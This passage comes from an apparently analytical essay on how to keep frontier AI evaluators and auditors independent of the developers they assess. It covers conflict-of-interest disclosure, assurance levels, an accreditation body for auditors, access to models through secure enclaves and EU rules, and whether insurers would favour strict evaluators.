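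Some of these gaps are in the checklist more than in the standard itself. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover a pending job offer or a recent job at the developer, even without a specific question about either. But the evaluator would then decide what is relevant, and an evaluator with an embarrassing tie has a reason to decide that it isn't. Adding a question about the past four years would remove that choice and take almost no effort.

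When Bak-Coleman first criticised the AI Evaluator Forum, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 in response. Two months earlier, the Forum had also published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which goes further in some respects. In it, more than 100 signatories say that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. This wording covers rivals as well as the developer under evaluation. It would also raise questions about an evaluator that sold its own products to AI companies.

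The letter's signatories also ask for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Guaranteed funding would remove the financial cost of a harsh verdict, which disclosure cannot do. However, the letter's conditions are not binding, and the signatories describe AEF-1 as an early example that needs far more work.

Stricter rules have to allow for the shortage of experts. Bak-Coleman mentions a useful compromise from American heart medicine, where a panel member with a relevant financial tie may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. An AI evaluator could let a former employee of the developer explain the developer's systems and help design tests, while colleagues without ties write the verdict.

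This compromise could avoid the loss of skill that made a complete ban backfire in an earlier example. If it cut the share of lenient evaluators from 10% to 2% and kept honest evaluators' error rate at 5%, the chance of a false pass would fall from 14.5% to 6.9%. That drop depends on keeping the conflicted experts from steering the verdict through the discussion, which a small team may find hard to do.

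Some evaluators already add their own rules. SecureBio, for example, follows principles that it describes as expanding on AEF-1. Voluntary rules like these mainly help identify careful evaluators, and are least useful against an evaluator that competes for business by being lenient.

### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. They recommend the lowest for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, auditors would see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

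Labelling audits by level would let customers and insurers tell a thorough audit from a quick one. If they preferred the higher level, developers would have a reason to pay for it and to grant the access it required.

Deeper audits mostly reduce honest mistakes. Suppose 10% of verdicts are lenient and honest evaluators miss 15% of unsafe systems. An unsafe system then has a 23.5% chance of passing. If better access cut the miss rate to 5%, that chance would fall to 14.5%, but even perfect access would leave it at 10%. The audit levels measure how well auditors can detect deception by the company. A lenient auditor with excellent access can still choose to overlook what it finds.

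To guard against leniency, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for an auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Long cooling-off periods, however, keep the people who know a developer's systems best from auditing them, which is a drawback in such a small field.

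They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that has supervised American auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also carry out the re-checks that AI evaluation lacks. Formal powers alone would not be enough, since Gujarat's board could already strike off dishonest auditors before the experiment, which added regular checks that were likely to expose a false report.

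A weak accreditation system could make things worse by giving careless audits official approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Access and secrecy

Even an evaluator that is assigned, well paid and frequently re-checked cannot find a fault in a system it is not allowed to see. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, says they engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Letting developers choose the timing and depth may be sensible when they want help, but it also lets them keep a strict evaluator away from the evidence that would lead to a fail.

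Draft EU rules would take part of the decision about access away from developers. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, the draft specifies access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers that run the model, as well as every level of access the developer gives its own employees. These powers belong to the European Commission, so an evaluator hired by the developer would still have to negotiate its own access.

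Random assignment could send the same evaluator to several rival developers, and each would worry that the evaluator might reveal its secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise material that auditors are not allowed to see. A summary written by the developer's own model would bring back some of the reliance on the company that an audit is supposed to remove.

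MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, used a secure enclave in an audit at Google DeepMind. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment where outsiders can analyse sensitive data without taking it away. Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for the audit. An enclave could make access less risky for a developer and so weaken secrecy as an excuse for refusing it. But if the developer decides what goes into the enclave, even an honest evaluator may have incomplete evidence.

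### Would insurers want a strict evaluator?

An insurer pays when things go wrong, so it should want an accurate verdict. Compulsory insurance could apply to developers, evaluators or both, with different effects.

If evaluators had to carry liability insurance, victims could recover more than a small evaluator owns. The evaluator's own losses would still be limited, so the insurance would discourage leniency only if lenient evaluators paid higher premiums. Suppose a policy covers $500 million, 1% of systems are unsafe, and each unsafe system that passes has a 5% chance of leading to a full claim. An honest evaluator that misses 5% of unsafe systems costs the insurer an expected $12,500 per assessment. An evaluator that passes everything costs it $250,000, or 20 times as much.

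An insurer that could tell lenient evaluators from strict ones would soon price the lenient ones out of the market. Catastrophic claims would be too rare to help much in telling them apart, but the insurer could use the results of re-checks and planted faults. Insurers also commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so victims of a knowingly false verdict might get nothing from the policy.

An insurer that covers a developer has a direct interest in the evaluation's verdict. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover from the frontier AI companies that governments buy from. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company recommends that financial institutions record a specific conclusion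 for each high-risk use of AI, including the remaining risks and the conditions of approval. It wants functionally independent staff to do the review, with outside experts where an institution lacks enough competence or independence.

Whether an insurer would insist on a strict evaluator depends on how much of the harm it covers. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and a strict evaluator would cut its probability from 1% to 0.2%. The public would save an expected $80 million. An insurer that covered only the first $500 million would save an expected $4 million.

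Suppose this insurer charges $15 million. It expects to pay $5 million in claims and keep $10 million if it uses a lenient evaluator, or pay $1 million and keep $14 million if it uses a strict one. But the developer may respond to a strict evaluator by moving to a less demanding insurer, so insisting on one is more profitable only if the developer is more than about 71% likely to stay (10 / 14).

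If the policy covered the full $10 billion and cost $110 million, the insurer would keep $10 million with the lenient evaluator and $90 million with the strict one. It should then insist on the strict evaluator even if the developer had only a 12% chance of staying. Compulsory insurance with a low limit could therefore leave insurers competing to accept lenient verdicts, while a high limit would make them much stricter. Few insurers would want to risk so much on one client, so cover on that scale might be hard to find.

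Insurers would probably be better at policing smaller, more frequent harms, such as faulty advice or leaks of customers' data. These produce enough claims to reveal which evaluators are reliable, and a policy can cover them in full. If a policy excluded catastrophes, the insurer would have no financial reason to care whether the evaluator looked for them.

Insurers can also benefit directly from a lenient verdict, as American life insurers did when inflated private ratings reduced the capital they had to hold against their bonds. A regulator that let insurers hold less capital when they covered certified AI models would create the same temptation. It could avoid this by basing the capital requirement on evaluations that the regulator, rather than the insurer, assigned.

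Some ties between insurers and evaluators already exist. Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, sits on METR's board, according to Bak-Coleman. The tie would matter if the insurer relied on METR's verdicts or recommended METR to its clients. Such ties are easy to overlook because AEF-1 focuses on the developer under evaluation.
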